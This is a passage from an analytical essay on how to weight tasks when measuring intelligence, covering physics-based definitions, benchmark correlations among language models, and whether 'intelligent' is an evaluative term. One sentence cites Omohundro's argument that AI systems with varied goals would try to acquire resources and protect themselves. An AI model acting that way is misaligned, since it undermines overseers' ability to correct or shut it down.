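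Özkural's theory is about predicting messages, and applying it to tasks would require further decisions. The smallest device that presents a real mountain to climb is presumably as big as a mountain, so the task would get almost no weight, while a simulation of the same mountain fits on a chip and would get far more. To handle everyday problems, Özkural lets the device use a "memory bank" of existing knowledge. A French dictionary in the memory bank would make a French test much simpler, just as it did on an ordinary reference machine.

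### Joules, bits and goals

Other proposals measure intelligence itself in physical terms. They often start from Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase information, about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at room temperature. Several definitions that draw on physics or information theory appeared in 2026 as preprints, which authors release without waiting for peer review. These definitions are proposals, not established results.

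Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as a ratio:

χ = W / I

I is the amount of information that the system irreversibly processes, for instance by erasing it. W is the work that the system causes in its surroundings. To calculate W, one compares what happens when the system acts with what would have happened if it had been passive, so a landslide that would have happened anyway doesn't count. W includes work far greater than the system's own effort, as when flipping one switch starts a large machine.

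W is the energy that the system puts into its surroundings minus any increase in the usable energy stored there. A frictionless crane that lifts ten tonnes of bricks by ten metres puts in about a million joules, but the raised bricks still store all of it, so W is zero. Knocking the bricks off their ledge releases that energy and makes W about a million joules. Striking a match and dropping it in a dry forest takes very little thought but could make W far larger, because a thousand tonnes of wood release about 15 trillion joules when they burn.

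Fagan offers a second ratio that counts only the work relevant to "externally specified goals". This ratio could be higher for the crane than for the fire if someone wants a wall, but that goal comes from outside the physics. The preprint also describes the first ratio as a measure of goal-directed work, although its formula contains no goal.

The boundary of the system matters as well. Suppose an engineer presses a button to blast rock in a quarry. The explosion is the same whether the boundary surrounds the engineer, who processes a great deal of information, or the detonator, which processes hardly any. Fagan recommends the boundary that gives the highest values for intelligence and for a related ratio that the preprint calls consciousness. The system must also be connected, and all outside influences must pass through its boundary. A detonator seems to meet these conditions, so its intelligence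 ratio could be far higher than the engineer's.

*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (Chattopadhyay, 2026) defines intelligence as the power to make unlikely but valid outcomes happen. A system that produces such an outcome with probability p scores (p − δ)/δ, where δ is the probability that passive processes would produce one. Suppose shaking a box of letter tiles produces an English sentence once in a million tries, and a program produces one in half of its tries. The program scores 499,999. If the tiles had whole words on them, shaking the box might produce a sentence once in a thousand tries, and the same program would score only 499.

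This formula has its own weighting, since success counts for more when the outcome would have been less likely without the system. But many unlikely outcomes are worthless, such as a beach with its pebbles in exact order of weight. To exclude noise, the formula requires outcomes to be valid, and Chattopadhyay says that what counts as valid depends on the domain. For a physical system, validity may only mean that the outcome is possible. For text, it may include grammar, factual consistency and relevance to the task.

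Chattopadhyay also proves a limit on the score. Suppose a system can multiply the chance of the outcomes it aims at by at most 1,001, and can't raise the chance of the others. If its internal model identifies only a tenth of the valid outcomes, weighted by their passive probability, its score can't exceed 100. The limit is a good reason to expect intelligent systems to have accurate models of what they could bring about. But the theorem takes the set of valid outcomes as given.

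Choi (2026) claims that the definition in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* needs no goals, "no externally defined reward, and no environment specification". The definition divides the logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can produce by the length of the system's description in bits. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help describe the other.

Multiplication is Choi's main example. A table of the 100 products of single digits takes about 700 bits and has a density of about 0.01. A program that multiplies numbers of any length takes about 800 bits. Its density rises from about 0.08 for ten-digit numbers to 8 for thousand-digit numbers, and keeps growing as the numbers get longer. Choi says that a system *knows* a domain if its density grows without limit in this way, and only memorises if it needs a longer description for each new answer.

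This usefully distinguishes a method from a list of answers, and it doesn't refer to anyone's aims. But Choi says that both parts of the ratio depend on the domain, such as arithmetic or chess, and on the level of description. The formula also doesn't measure correctness. An addition program that never carries produces about as many different answers as a correct one, from a slightly shorter description, so it could score higher. Choi accepts that a system that gives wrong answers can be a powerful generaliser, and leaves correctness to whatever standard the domain has.

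The definition doesn't give a natural way to compare different systems either. A human brain and a short program for addition both count as knowing, because both densities grow without limit. At any fixed size, the program has a far higher density, since Choi puts the brain's description at around 10¹⁴ bits. When a system works in several domains, Choi adds the logarithms of the numbers of outputs. A tester who allows thousand-digit numbers instead of hundred-digit ones therefore makes arithmetic count for about ten times as much relative to chess.

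### The same physics with a different goal

In *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, Djordjevic (2026) argues that physical measures need a filter for usefulness, because crystals, flames and hurricanes also create order. The preprint separates how much a system can do from how efficiently it learns, and measures efficiency as the useful information gained per unit of energy dissipated. Information is useful if it helps the system predict or control whatever matters for its survival or its goal.

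In Djordjevic's toy example, an agent sees two random bits. The first shows which of two actions is safe, and the second is irrelevant. Three agents train for eight rounds. One stores the first bit, one stores both, and one stores only the second. Djordjevic calculates each agent's energy use from Landauer's minimum. The first column of scores below comes from the preprint, and the second column uses the same formula for a world in which the second bit shows the safe action.

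| Information stored | Energy used (multiples of the minimum for one bit) | Score if the first bit matters | Score if the second bit matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | 16 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Both bits | 24 | 0.0417 | 0.0417 |
| Second bit | 16 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The agents' memories and energy use are the same in both cases, but the order is reversed. Measuring the agents alone could not show which order is right, because the cases differ in what the agents need to know. Djordjevic accepts this and describes the goal as a parameter, not "something derived from physics alone". Measuring how much a system can do requires another choice, because the measure averages the system's success over a "reference distribution" of environments, which weights the tasks.

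One could argue that nature makes survival the goal for living things, since organisms that don't survive leave no descendants. This would help us compare two bacteria, but it is less useful for judging a chess program, which doesn't need to survive, or a person who risks death to rescue a stranger.

### From common to important

If scientists could list every process in the universe and how often it occurs, most of the list would matter to no agent. More molecular collisions happen in a glass of water in one second than there have been conversations in human history, so weighting tasks by frequency alone would put nearly all the weight on predicting collisions.

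Someone has to choose a scale, a place and a period to get a reasonable test. To a bacterium, water feels as thick as syrup and gravity hardly matters, while an elephant can die from a short fall. Rain is common in Scotland and unknown on Mars. Almost nobody wrote computer programs in 1940, and millions of people do now. A tester who counts only human-scale events on Earth in this century will get a familiar list, but only because these limits select the events that affect people today.

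Even within those limits, a task's frequency is not always a good measure of its importance. An airline pilot may land safely thousands of times and never have to land without engines, but passengers have good reason to care whether the pilot could. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe a similar problem in biology. Many species greatly outnumber humans although their individual members adapt poorly, so a species' population is a bad guide to its members' adaptability. For this reason, the researchers' distribution gives every agent the same body.

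The frequency of a task matters once its stakes are known. If an emergency happens on one flight in 100,000 and a bad landing would kill 200 people, multiplying the two numbers gives the average number of lives the pilot's skill saves per flight. Accident records can supply the first number and be used to estimate the second. But to compare emergency landings with punctuality, a tester also needs to know how many hours of delay would be as bad as one death, and the records don't contain that information.

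Defenders of a physical weighting can reply that some tasks matter whatever one's goal is. A robot that builds hospitals and one that builds prisons both have to lift things, find their way around and predict what will fall over. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro made the related argument that AI systems with very different goals would mostly try to acquire resources and protect themselves. If almost every agent needs certain abilities, those abilities deserve some weight on any reasonable test, whatever the tester's aims.

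The physical world can rule out some extreme weightings of tasks, such as one that gives half of the total weight to a single patternless game. But agents with different bodies and jobs deal with different parts of that world. A program that trades shares never has to lift anything, and people keep its computers running. Even when physical facts show which abilities are useful, they don't show how much each should count. Two robots may both need balance and foresight, but one may need much more foresight than the other.

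"Almost every goal" also requires some way of counting goals, which is as difficult as counting tasks for the same reason. In Djordjevic's example, suppose the first bit matters with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. The agent that stores only the first bit averages 0.0625p, and the agent that stores both always scores about 0.0417, so the first agent ranks higher only if p is more than two thirds. If the two goals are equally likely, the agent that stores both bits ranks first, although it is not the best agent for either goal.

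The argument is a reason to give ARC-AGI-3's games some weight when comparing GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Agents with many different goals would need the skill the games test whenever they came to a new place, while an agent far from people might never need the scholarship in Humanity's Last Exam. But the argument doesn't show whether the games should get enough weight to put Astra ahead.

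## Do abilities vary together so closely that the weighting hardly matters?

Physical facts don't determine how much each task should count, but a tester may not need an exact weighting. If systems that do well at one task usually do well at the others, very different weightings will rank the systems in nearly the same order. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 swap ranks when the weights change, but they could be an exception.

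### How correlation reduces the effect of weights

Suppose many systems take ten tests, and the scores on each test have a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. Every pair of tests has the same correlation r, which is 1 if the scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated. One tester adds up the scores on the first five tests and another adds up the scores on the last five, so they disagree completely about which tests count.

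Each total has a variance of 5 + 20r, because it contains five variances of 1 and 20 covariances of r, one for each test paired with each of the four others. The covariance between the two totals is 25r, because each of the first five tests pairs with each of the last five. The correlation between the totals is therefore:

25r / (5 + 20r) = r / (r + 0.2(1 − r))

This is 0.88 if r is 0.6, and 0.56 if r is 0.2.

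Most testers disagree less than this. In the last two columns of the table, both testers use all ten tests, but one gives double weight to the first five and the other to the last five. The percentages are the chance that two randomly chosen systems switch order, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

| Correlation between tests | Correlation of totals (separate halves) | Pairs that change places | Correlation of totals (double weights) | Pairs that change places |
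|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 31% | 0.94 | 11% |
| 0.6 | 0.88 | 16% | 0.99 | 5% |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 10% | 0.99 | 3% |

The American statistician Samuel Wilks proved a general result of this kind in 1938. Roughly, if tests correlate positively, almost any two composites with positive weights correlate more strongly as the number of tests grows. With fifty tests in each half instead of five, the 0.56 in the table would rise to 0.93.

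This doesn't help if one tester puts nearly all the weight on a single task, as Hibbard's chess machine does. When r is 0.6, one test has a correlation of only 0.75 with the average of the other nine, and adding more tests to the average cannot raise it above 0.78. The pairs of systems that change places mostly have similar totals, and those are often the pairs people argue about.

### People and language models

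People's scores on different mental tests correlate positively. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that researchers have found this pattern in many populations and sets of tests. They often summarise it with the first *principal component*, the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between the people tested. This component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance, whereas it would account for only about 10% if ten tests were unrelated.

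The pattern is usually even stronger in language models, the programs behind chatbots. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes a large early study in which David Ilić and Gilles Gignac compared 591 models on 12 benchmarks (standard tests for AI) and found an average correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used scores that Artificial Analysis published in July 2026. Across the 96 entries with scores on all 12 benchmarks, counting the same model at different effort settings separately, every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.79. With a correlation that high in the ten-test example, about one pair of systems in ten would change places when the testers use separate halves of the tests.

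*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also takes its data from Artificial Analysis, so its result and Zhu's aren't independent. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) covers benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps.

| Study | Systems | Benchmarks | Variance along the main dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
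| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* | 8 | 54 | 74% |

The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because eight systems can differ along at most seven dimensions, however many benchmarks they take. It also comes from models that all used the same harness, and the share fell to 67% when the harness varied too.

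Another way to check is to predict a model's unmeasured scores from its measured ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. From a model's scores on five benchmarks, they predicted its other scores with a median error of 3.93 points. That error is small when comparing a weak model with a strong one, but it is more than half of the 6.4 points between Astra and Opus 5 on Humanity's Last Exam.

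The research organisation Epoch AI relies on these correlations for its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. It found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the index's statistical model, which places the abilities of AI systems and the difficulties of benchmarks on a single scale. The index can't show that ability has only one dimension, because the model assumes it does.

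### What one dimension leaves out

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* therefore reports a separate analysis of the data without this assumption. The first component accounts for about half of the variance. A second, borderline component is high for models that are good at working with computers but weak at vision and advanced maths. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. So a tester who cares most about computer use could rank those two companies' models differently from one who cares most about maths, even if they agree about most other models.

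To look for abilities that a single dimension misses, Zhu also hid one benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other eleven. For benchmarks that imitate paid work, three factors predicted scores slightly better than one, reducing the average squared error by 0.037 on a scale where scores have a variance of 1. But one factor predicted better when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, so this is only modest evidence that the extra factors matter.

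Tests designed for people reveal larger gaps. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) reports that AI systems of the time could solve only about half of such tests, although many were simple. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the resulting profile as "jagged", with a lot of knowledge but serious weaknesses in abilities such as long-term memory.

A jagged profile is compatible with a strong general factor, because correlations depend only on how the models differ from one another. If every model fails a memory test, a factor analysis can't detect the missing ability. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) makes the same point about any ability that the tests don't measure or that doesn't vary among the sampled models.

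However, the weights matter a great deal when a tester compares one of these models with a person. Suppose a model scores 95 for knowledge and 5 for memory, while a person scores 60 and 70. The model ranks higher only if knowledge counts for more than 65% of the total.

Haznitrama and colleagues found that the version of a puzzle that is harder for people can be easier for models. In Raven's matrices, the test-taker works out which pattern completes a grid. People get about 81% right when the patterns are pictures, but a small group got 43–44% when the patterns were strings of symbols. The models generally did better with symbols than with pictures. Their picture scores had almost no correlation with their average on standard benchmarks (0.09), but with only ten models, the true correlation could be much higher. The models' combined score on this and two other psychological tests did correlate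 strongly with the benchmark average (0.86).

When a system's abilities are uneven, we also have to decide whether a strength should make up for a weakness. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares AI systems under averages that penalise low scores to different degrees. A system with scores of 90, 90 and 10 beats one with three scores of 60 on the ordinary average, by 63 to 60. On the harmonic average, which penalises low scores more, it loses by about 25 to 60. Both averages weight the three abilities equally, so agreeing on the weights wouldn't settle which system ranks higher.

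### Is there something behind the correlations?

Spearman called the general factor in people's scores *g* and thought of it as a kind of mental energy. The psychologist Arthur Jensen later linked it to the speed or efficiency of the brain. If a single cause of this sort exists, intelligence might be a *natural kind*, a category that reflects a division in nature rather than the interests of the people classifying. Gold is an example. Its colour, density and melting point go together because every gold atom has 79 protons.

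This would provide a reason for choosing particular weights. Each test would count according to how accurately it measured g, not how much anyone cared about the task, so a dull puzzle could deserve more weight than a valuable job.

But in 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that overlapping skills are enough to produce positive correlations without a single common cause. Suppose people have 100 unrelated skills, and each test score is the sum of a random 60 of them. Two tests will share about 36 skills, so their correlation will be about 36/60, or 0.6. The first component of ten such tests would account for about 64% of the variance, although no skill is more general than any other.

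Abilities can also strengthen one another as people grow up. A large vocabulary makes reading easier, for example, and reading teaches new words, so a child with a small advantage in one may end up ahead in both. The psychologist Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed this explanation, known as *mutualism*, in 2006.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues draw on this kind of objection when they say that factor analysis can't rule out other causal structures. They add that one can still use g as shorthand for the correlations without claiming that it causes anything. Krakauer similarly distinguishes g as a statistical pattern from g as a single mental capacity.

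Some philosophers define natural kinds more loosely, requiring only that a stable mechanism keep a group of properties together. Intelligence might qualify if mutualism is right. But the tests would then have no hidden quantity to measure, so calling intelligence a natural kind wouldn't determine the weights.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, reject the idea of a hidden intelligence and would instead evaluate models by their generality, defined as average performance over a distribution of tasks. This avoids any claim about causes, but someone still has to choose the distribution, which is itself a weighting. The paper also shows that the choice can matter, since language models rank differently on the early ARC-AGI puzzles than on LMArena, a site where people vote for the answers they prefer.

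Someone who only wants to rank existing systems can ignore the cause of the correlation, because the formula for the two totals depends only on r. The cause matters to a tester who wants to know whether the correlation will hold for next year's systems.

### Why AI models improve together

Benchmark scores correlate partly because newer models are better at almost everything. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary correlate among children because older children have larger feet and know more words. Suppose scores on two unrelated skills each rise by ten points a year, while models of the same age differ randomly, with a standard deviation of ten points. If release dates are spread evenly over five years, the two scores will have a correlation of about 0.68, compared with about 0.08 among models released within a single year.

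Adjusting for release dates doesn't remove the correlation between real benchmarks, so they correlate for other reasons too. When Krakauer removed the average improvement over time, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu found that release dates explained about half of the variation in the main factor, and that adjusting for them reduced the factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variance by 14.9 percentage points. Zhu doesn't treat the variation explained by release dates as mere noise, since newer models really are more capable.

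Model size has a similar effect. Kearns compared models on 19 tasks and found that controlling for size reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. In the ten-test example, this would lower the correlation between the two totals from 0.90 to 0.82. Kearns concluded that the main factor was largely a proxy for size.

Kearns's results also show that the strength of the main factor depends on the scale used for the scores. On the raw scores, it accounted for 72% of the shared variance. In Kearns's preferred model, which includes size and uses a logistic formula to stretch differences near the top and bottom of the range, two factors accounted for 41% and 36%. The logistic formula produced almost the same split (41% and 37%) without size, so changing the scale alone can make a general factor look much weaker.

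Krakauer points out that language models also train on overlapping internet text, and that developers know the benchmarks and try to do well on them. Epoch describes two possible explanations for the general dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many kinds of task, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and do so because customers want models that can do many things.

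Both worlds would produce similar benchmark scores. Epoch treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced maths. If that is right, the correlations depend partly on companies' plans, and could weaken if one company built models for maths and another built them for secretarial work.

### Other systems and other tests

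In an extreme case, every system is a specialist that passes one of the ten tests and fails the other nine, with equal numbers of systems specialising in each test. The correlation between any two tests is then −1/9. The formula gives a correlation of −1 between the two testers' totals, so one tester ranks low every system that the other ranks high.

Chess engines, translation programs and protein-folding systems are much closer to this than chatbots are. A natural measure would have to cover all of these and animals too, so a factor found only in language models isn't enough. Krakauer mentions evidence of a general factor in mice. This means mice that do well at some tasks tend to do well at others, but it doesn't show how to compare a mouse with a pigeon.

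The general factor also depends on which tests people include. Suppose one set has six maths tests and two language tests, and another has two maths tests and six language tests. Tests of the same kind correlate at 0.8, and tests of different kinds correlate at 0.3. In each set, the first component accounts for 66% of the variance, which looks like strong evidence for a general factor. But maths has about 85% of the component's weight in the first set and 15% in the second, and the two general factors correlate at only about 0.61.

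Whoever chooses the tests can therefore influence the factor, and their choice may reflect what they value. Defenders of g can reply that the choice matters little if very different sets of tests produce the same factor. Krakauer cites a 2004 study by Wendy Johnson and her colleagues in which the general factors from separately developed sets of tests correlated above 0.95. Someone who objected to one set could use another and get nearly the same ranking of people.

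This is a good reply whether or not g has a single cause, but it applies only to the kinds of test that the researchers tried. People's scores on written and spoken puzzles could all correlate closely with one another and still predict little about how well they cook, comfort a friend or find their way through a forest.

The same reply partly works for language models, since benchmarks in different categories mostly rank them similarly. A tester can use almost any broad mixture of benchmarks to tell a weak model from a much stronger one, without justifying each weight. The reply is less useful for strong models released at about the same time. Krakauer found that the first component's share of the variance fell to 64% among the most recent group of models, though that group had only four models, far too few to confirm a change.

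As a better test, Epoch suggests finding an unusual benchmark that developers haven't trained for and seeing whether scores on it also follow the general dimension. But people outside the companies don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for the models.

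## Is "intelligent" a term of praise as well as a description?

Parents are usually more pleased to hear that their child is intelligent than that she is right-handed. This suggests that "intelligent" is a thick term, which evaluates as well as describes. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues infer that nobody can define or measure intelligence without relying on values. If they are right, we should expect that program length, physics and correlations do not determine the weights. But philosophers disagree about how thick terms evaluate, and on some accounts "intelligent" could be a compliment without values influencing the weights.

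### Can one separate the praise from the description?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bernard Williams described thick concepts as both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world". "Brutal" is guided by the world because an act has to be violent or harsh to count as brutal, and it guides action because an act's brutality is often a reason not to do it. "Intelligent" seems to have both features, since a person who never learns from mistakes isn't intelligent, and an employer often has a reason to hire someone who is. But a word can have both features without being evaluative. "Waterproof" is an ordinary description, even though whether a coat is waterproof depends on the facts and hikers have a reason to buy one that is.

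R. M. Hare and many later philosophers thought that one could, in principle, split a thick concept into a neutral description and an evaluation. In the simplest version of this view, the description alone determines what the concept applies to. If "intelligent" means "learns quickly and solves many kinds of new problem", plus a note of approval, a tester can leave out the approval and still rank the same systems in the same order. Someone would still have to decide how much each kind of problem counts, but the approval wouldn't help with that.

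John McDowell objected in 1981 that there may be no neutral description that covers the same cases as a thick concept. He imagined an outsider who tries to learn how a community uses such a word without understanding why its members care about the things they apply it to. The outsider could memorise past uses but might be unable to predict new ones, because the things might have nothing in common except their importance to the community. An octopus opening a jar, a comedian's quick reply and a proof in number theory have little in common, and perhaps they all count as intelligent only because people admire them. If so, no fixed list of tasks could replace the concept, and testers would have to judge each new kind of system by their sense of what deserves admiration.

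Changing attitudes to arithmetic are a possible example. Quick mental arithmetic used to impress people more than it does now. McDowell's supporters could say that calculators made the skill less valuable, so it became less central to the concept of intelligence. Hare's supporters could say that calculators showed that a device can do sums without being able to learn anything else. Both explanations fit, so the change doesn't settle the dispute.

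Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka suggested in 2009 that even if a word's description and evaluation are separable, the evaluation can still partly determine what the word applies to. On their account, for example, calling a distribution of money "just" means claiming that it is good because of certain features of how it divides the money. The word's meaning doesn't specify those features, so people can argue about whether they involve equality or desert. If "intelligent" works like this, it means roughly "good because of certain features of how it learns and reasons". Two testers who disagree about whether musical skill counts would then be disagreeing about what makes a mind good. For someone choosing weights, whether the evaluation helps select what counts therefore matters more than whether it can be separated from the description.

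### Praise that isn't part of the meaning

Pekka Väyrynen, who wrote the Encyclopedia's entry, argues instead in *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013) that speakers usually convey an evaluation when they use a thick term, but that the evaluation isn't part of what the term means. *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive* (Willemsen and Reuter, 2021) compares this kind of view to what happens when someone says she ate some of the cookies. Listeners assume she didn't eat all of them, although "some" doesn't mean "not all".

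Väyrynen pays particular attention to words such as "lewd", which usually convey an evaluation that many people reject. Someone who sees nothing wrong with an overt sexual display may refuse to call it lewd. On Väyrynen's view, she may be refusing to convey disapproval, even if disapproval is not part of the word's meaning. "Intelligent" would similarly convey praise because most listeners assume that it is good to be able to learn and reason. In a society that distrusted clever people, the word could have the same meaning without conveying praise.

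This would let a tester define intelligence without approving of it, but it wouldn't determine how much weight to give each ability, since a neutral word can also leave that open.

### Can speakers take the praise back?

Willemsen and Reuter tested the two accounts of the evaluation by asking whether speakers can cancel it. If the evaluation is only suggested, a speaker should be able to call Amy friendly and then deny saying anything positive about her. If it is part of the meaning, the denial should sound like a contradiction, as when someone calls an object a couch but denies calling it furniture. The researchers recruited 868 English speakers and analysed the answers of the 779 who passed a short training round. The participants rated how far each speaker contradicted herself, from 1 ("definitely not") to 9 ("definitely yes").

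| What the speaker takes back | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Part of the meaning (a couch is furniture) | 7.33 |
| Criticism of behaviour ("rude") | 7.29 |
| Criticism of character ("rude") | 7.21 |
| Praise of character ("friendly") | 6.22 |
| Praise of behaviour ("friendly") | 5.98 |
| A general suggestion ("some" suggests "not all") | 3.04 |
| A suggestion that depends on the situation | 2.70 |

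The evaluations were much harder to take back than the suggestions, which counts against Väyrynen's account, at least for these words. But Willemsen and Reuter point out that some things are hard to take back even when the speaker doesn't directly assert them. For example, "Tom has stopped smoking" takes for granted that he used to smoke. *Building Evaluation into Language* (2016) argues that thick terms convey evaluations in this way.

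"Intelligent" was not among the twelve terms in the experiment. The six positive terms were "compassionate", "courageous", "friendly", "generous", "honest" and "virtuous", which all describe moral or social qualities. Speakers could take back praise more easily than criticism, so "intelligent" might also score lower than "rude" or "cruel".

The test also does not reliably distinguish terms of praise from words for things that people happen to like. It would sound odd to call a coat waterproof and then deny saying anything positive about it, because everyone knows what coats are for. *An experimental and computational study of thick terms* (2022) found that how pleasant a word is and which words it tends to appear with both help predict how easily speakers can cancel its evaluation.

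A later study, *Thickness is more than affective valence* (2026), suggests that pleasantness isn't the whole explanation. It compared thick terms with descriptive words that are about equally pleasant or unpleasant, in English, Dutch and Italian, and the two kinds of word still had different effects. The study gives "smart" as an example of a thick term, and it found no reliable difference between moral terms and terms about knowledge or beauty. This is some reason to expect "intelligent" to behave like "courageous". But the study also found no reliable difference between positive and negative terms, which conflicts with the earlier result.

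Words that normally express praise don't always do so. Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference*, describe uses of positive moral terms that convey little or no admiration. Calling a cashier honest for giving the right change could be one example. Similarly, an astronomer who looks for intelligent life isn't praising that life by calling it intelligent.

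### Villains and dangerous machines

People also call villains intelligent. Sherlock Holmes calls his enemy Moriarty a genius, and someone who warns that a highly intelligent machine could plan a cyberattack doesn't approve of the machine. These examples seem to show that "intelligent" is a neutral description.

But we can judge that someone performs well without approving of them morally. The philosopher Peter Geach made a similar point about "good" in 1956, when he observed that a good burglar isn't necessarily good, although a red car is red. The psychologist Howard Gardner notes that Goethe and Goebbels both used German with great skill. Moriarty's plans can likewise be good as plans, so his example doesn't rule out that "intelligent" is praise of this limited kind.

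However, this limited praise does little to support value-laden weights. Once people have agreed that burgling well means getting into the house and escaping unseen, a police officer can tell who does it well without liking burglary. Such a judgement could also be part of a natural measure, since calling a clock "accurate" appraises it by a standard that anyone can check. The difficulty comes when someone has to decide how much each of several standards counts, such as opening locks and avoiding arrest.

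Some languages have a word close to "intelligence" that includes a moral standard. The psychologist Robert Serpell studied the word *nzelu* among Chewa speakers in Zambia. It combines quickness of mind with social responsibility, so a quick but selfish child doesn't fully have it. If an English speaker calls the fictional criminal Moriarty intelligent, *nzelu* may therefore not be a simple translation.

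### A word used to rank people

The philosopher Stephen Cave argues in *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020) that intelligence is value-laden because powerful people have used it to justify their power. He starts with Plato, who thought the ideal ruler would be a philosopher. Plato's pupil Aristotle claimed that people with more reason should rule those with less. He placed men above women, and those who worked with their minds above those who worked with their bodies. European writers later defended colonial rule in a similar way, claiming that the colonised peoples were not intelligent enough to govern themselves.

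In the late nineteenth century, the English scientist Francis Galton tried to show that mental ability was inherited and determined success in life. He coined the word "eugenics" for improving a population by controlling who has children. Cave reports that "intelligence" was not yet a common word in English, and that its rise was closely tied to the eugenics movement. Lewis Terman, who published the Stanford-Binet test in 1916, predicted that research would find large racial differences in intelligence. During the First World War, American psychologists tested 1.75 million army recruits, and Carl Brigham used the results to rank groups of Europeans and Black Americans. Brigham later admitted that his analysis had no basis, but it had already helped the case for stricter immigration laws.

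This history shows that calling someone intelligent has often meant giving them a higher status. As Cave accepts, it doesn't show that every measure of intelligence must be biased. He takes no position on the science of general intelligence and doesn't propose giving up the word.

The army tests, which Stephen Jay Gould described in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), provide more direct evidence about weights. One question was whether Crisco, an American cooking fat, was a medicine, a disinfectant, a toothpaste or a food. Questions like this gave weight to familiarity with American life, and immigrants' average scores rose with the number of years they had lived in the United States. Brigham treated the scores as evidence of inherited ability. But one can criticise that choice without deciding whether "intelligent" is a compliment, because the Crisco question was a bad test of inherited ability.

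A word's origins also don't determine what scientists can use it for. Many eighteenth-century chemists thought heat was a weightless fluid. Physicists kept the word but now use it for energy that passes between bodies because of a difference in temperature. They also ignore the impression that a metal railing is colder than the wooden bench beside it, since the two can have the same temperature. A scientist could similarly redefine intelligence and drop its old associations with rank.

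One difference is that redefining heat didn't make anyone look better. In 1938, the philosopher Charles Stevenson described *persuasive definitions*, which give a familiar word a new meaning while keeping its emotional force. Even if a company clearly defined intelligence as skill at office work, readers might still admire its product for reasons unrelated to office work.

Cave discusses a claim that could mislead readers in a similar way. In a 2014 article, Stephen Hawking and three co-authors wrote that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence. Cave replies that this is true only if "intelligence" covers all human talents. He quotes the psychologist Ian Deary, who says that intelligence tests don't measure creativity, wisdom, leadership or altruism. So a machine's high score on such a test isn't evidence that it has all the talents that built civilisation.

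### Who decides what counts as intelligent?

Whether "intelligent" expresses approval is a separate question from whether deciding what is intelligent requires a value judgement. Writers often treat the two as one. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, for example, argue that intelligence is value-laden because it is a thick concept, meaning one that both describes and evaluates. But "Olympic champion" is high praise, and officials can identify the champion in a race by timing it. A neutral term can also require value judgements to apply, as "consumer price index" does. Only the need for a value judgement would directly affect how much each task counts in measuring intelligence.

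In "IQ, Heritability and Inequality" (1974), Ned Block and Gerald Dworkin responded to the common argument that IQ tests measure intelligence because their scores predict success at school and work. They replied that success also depends on things such as persistence and family background, so a test could predict success without measuring intelligence. Using success as the standard can also bring in values, because someone has to decide what success is. If schools reward essays more than carpentry, a test designed to predict school marks will give more weight to the abilities that essays require.

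Test-makers have sometimes adjusted their tests' content to produce a particular result. When Terman and Maud Merrill revised the Stanford-Binet in 1937, they avoided questions on which one sex did much better than the other, so boys and girls had similar average scores. This may have been sensible, but it meant that the averages couldn't be used as independent evidence that the sexes were equally intelligent.

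Howard Gardner's *Frames of Mind* (1983) defined an intelligence as an ability to solve problems, or make products, that at least one culture values. Gardner proposed seven intelligences, including musical and bodily ones. He also used scientific criteria, such as whether brain damage can destroy an ability while leaving others intact. The ability to recognise faces did well on some of these criteria, but Gardner gave it as an example of an ability that cultures don't seem to value highly. A purely scientific definition would not exclude it for that reason.

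Gardner's definition excludes few abilities, since some culture probably values almost any difficult skill. It also doesn't set how much music should count compared with mathematics, and Gardner opposed combining the intelligences into one score. In 2006, Beth Visser and her colleagues gave 200 adults tests of eight proposed intelligences. Tests of language, logic and spatial skill were closely related to a general factor, but tests of musical and bodily skill were less so. A tester who made music and movement a large share of the score could therefore rank people quite differently from one who left them out.

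### What do ordinary people count?

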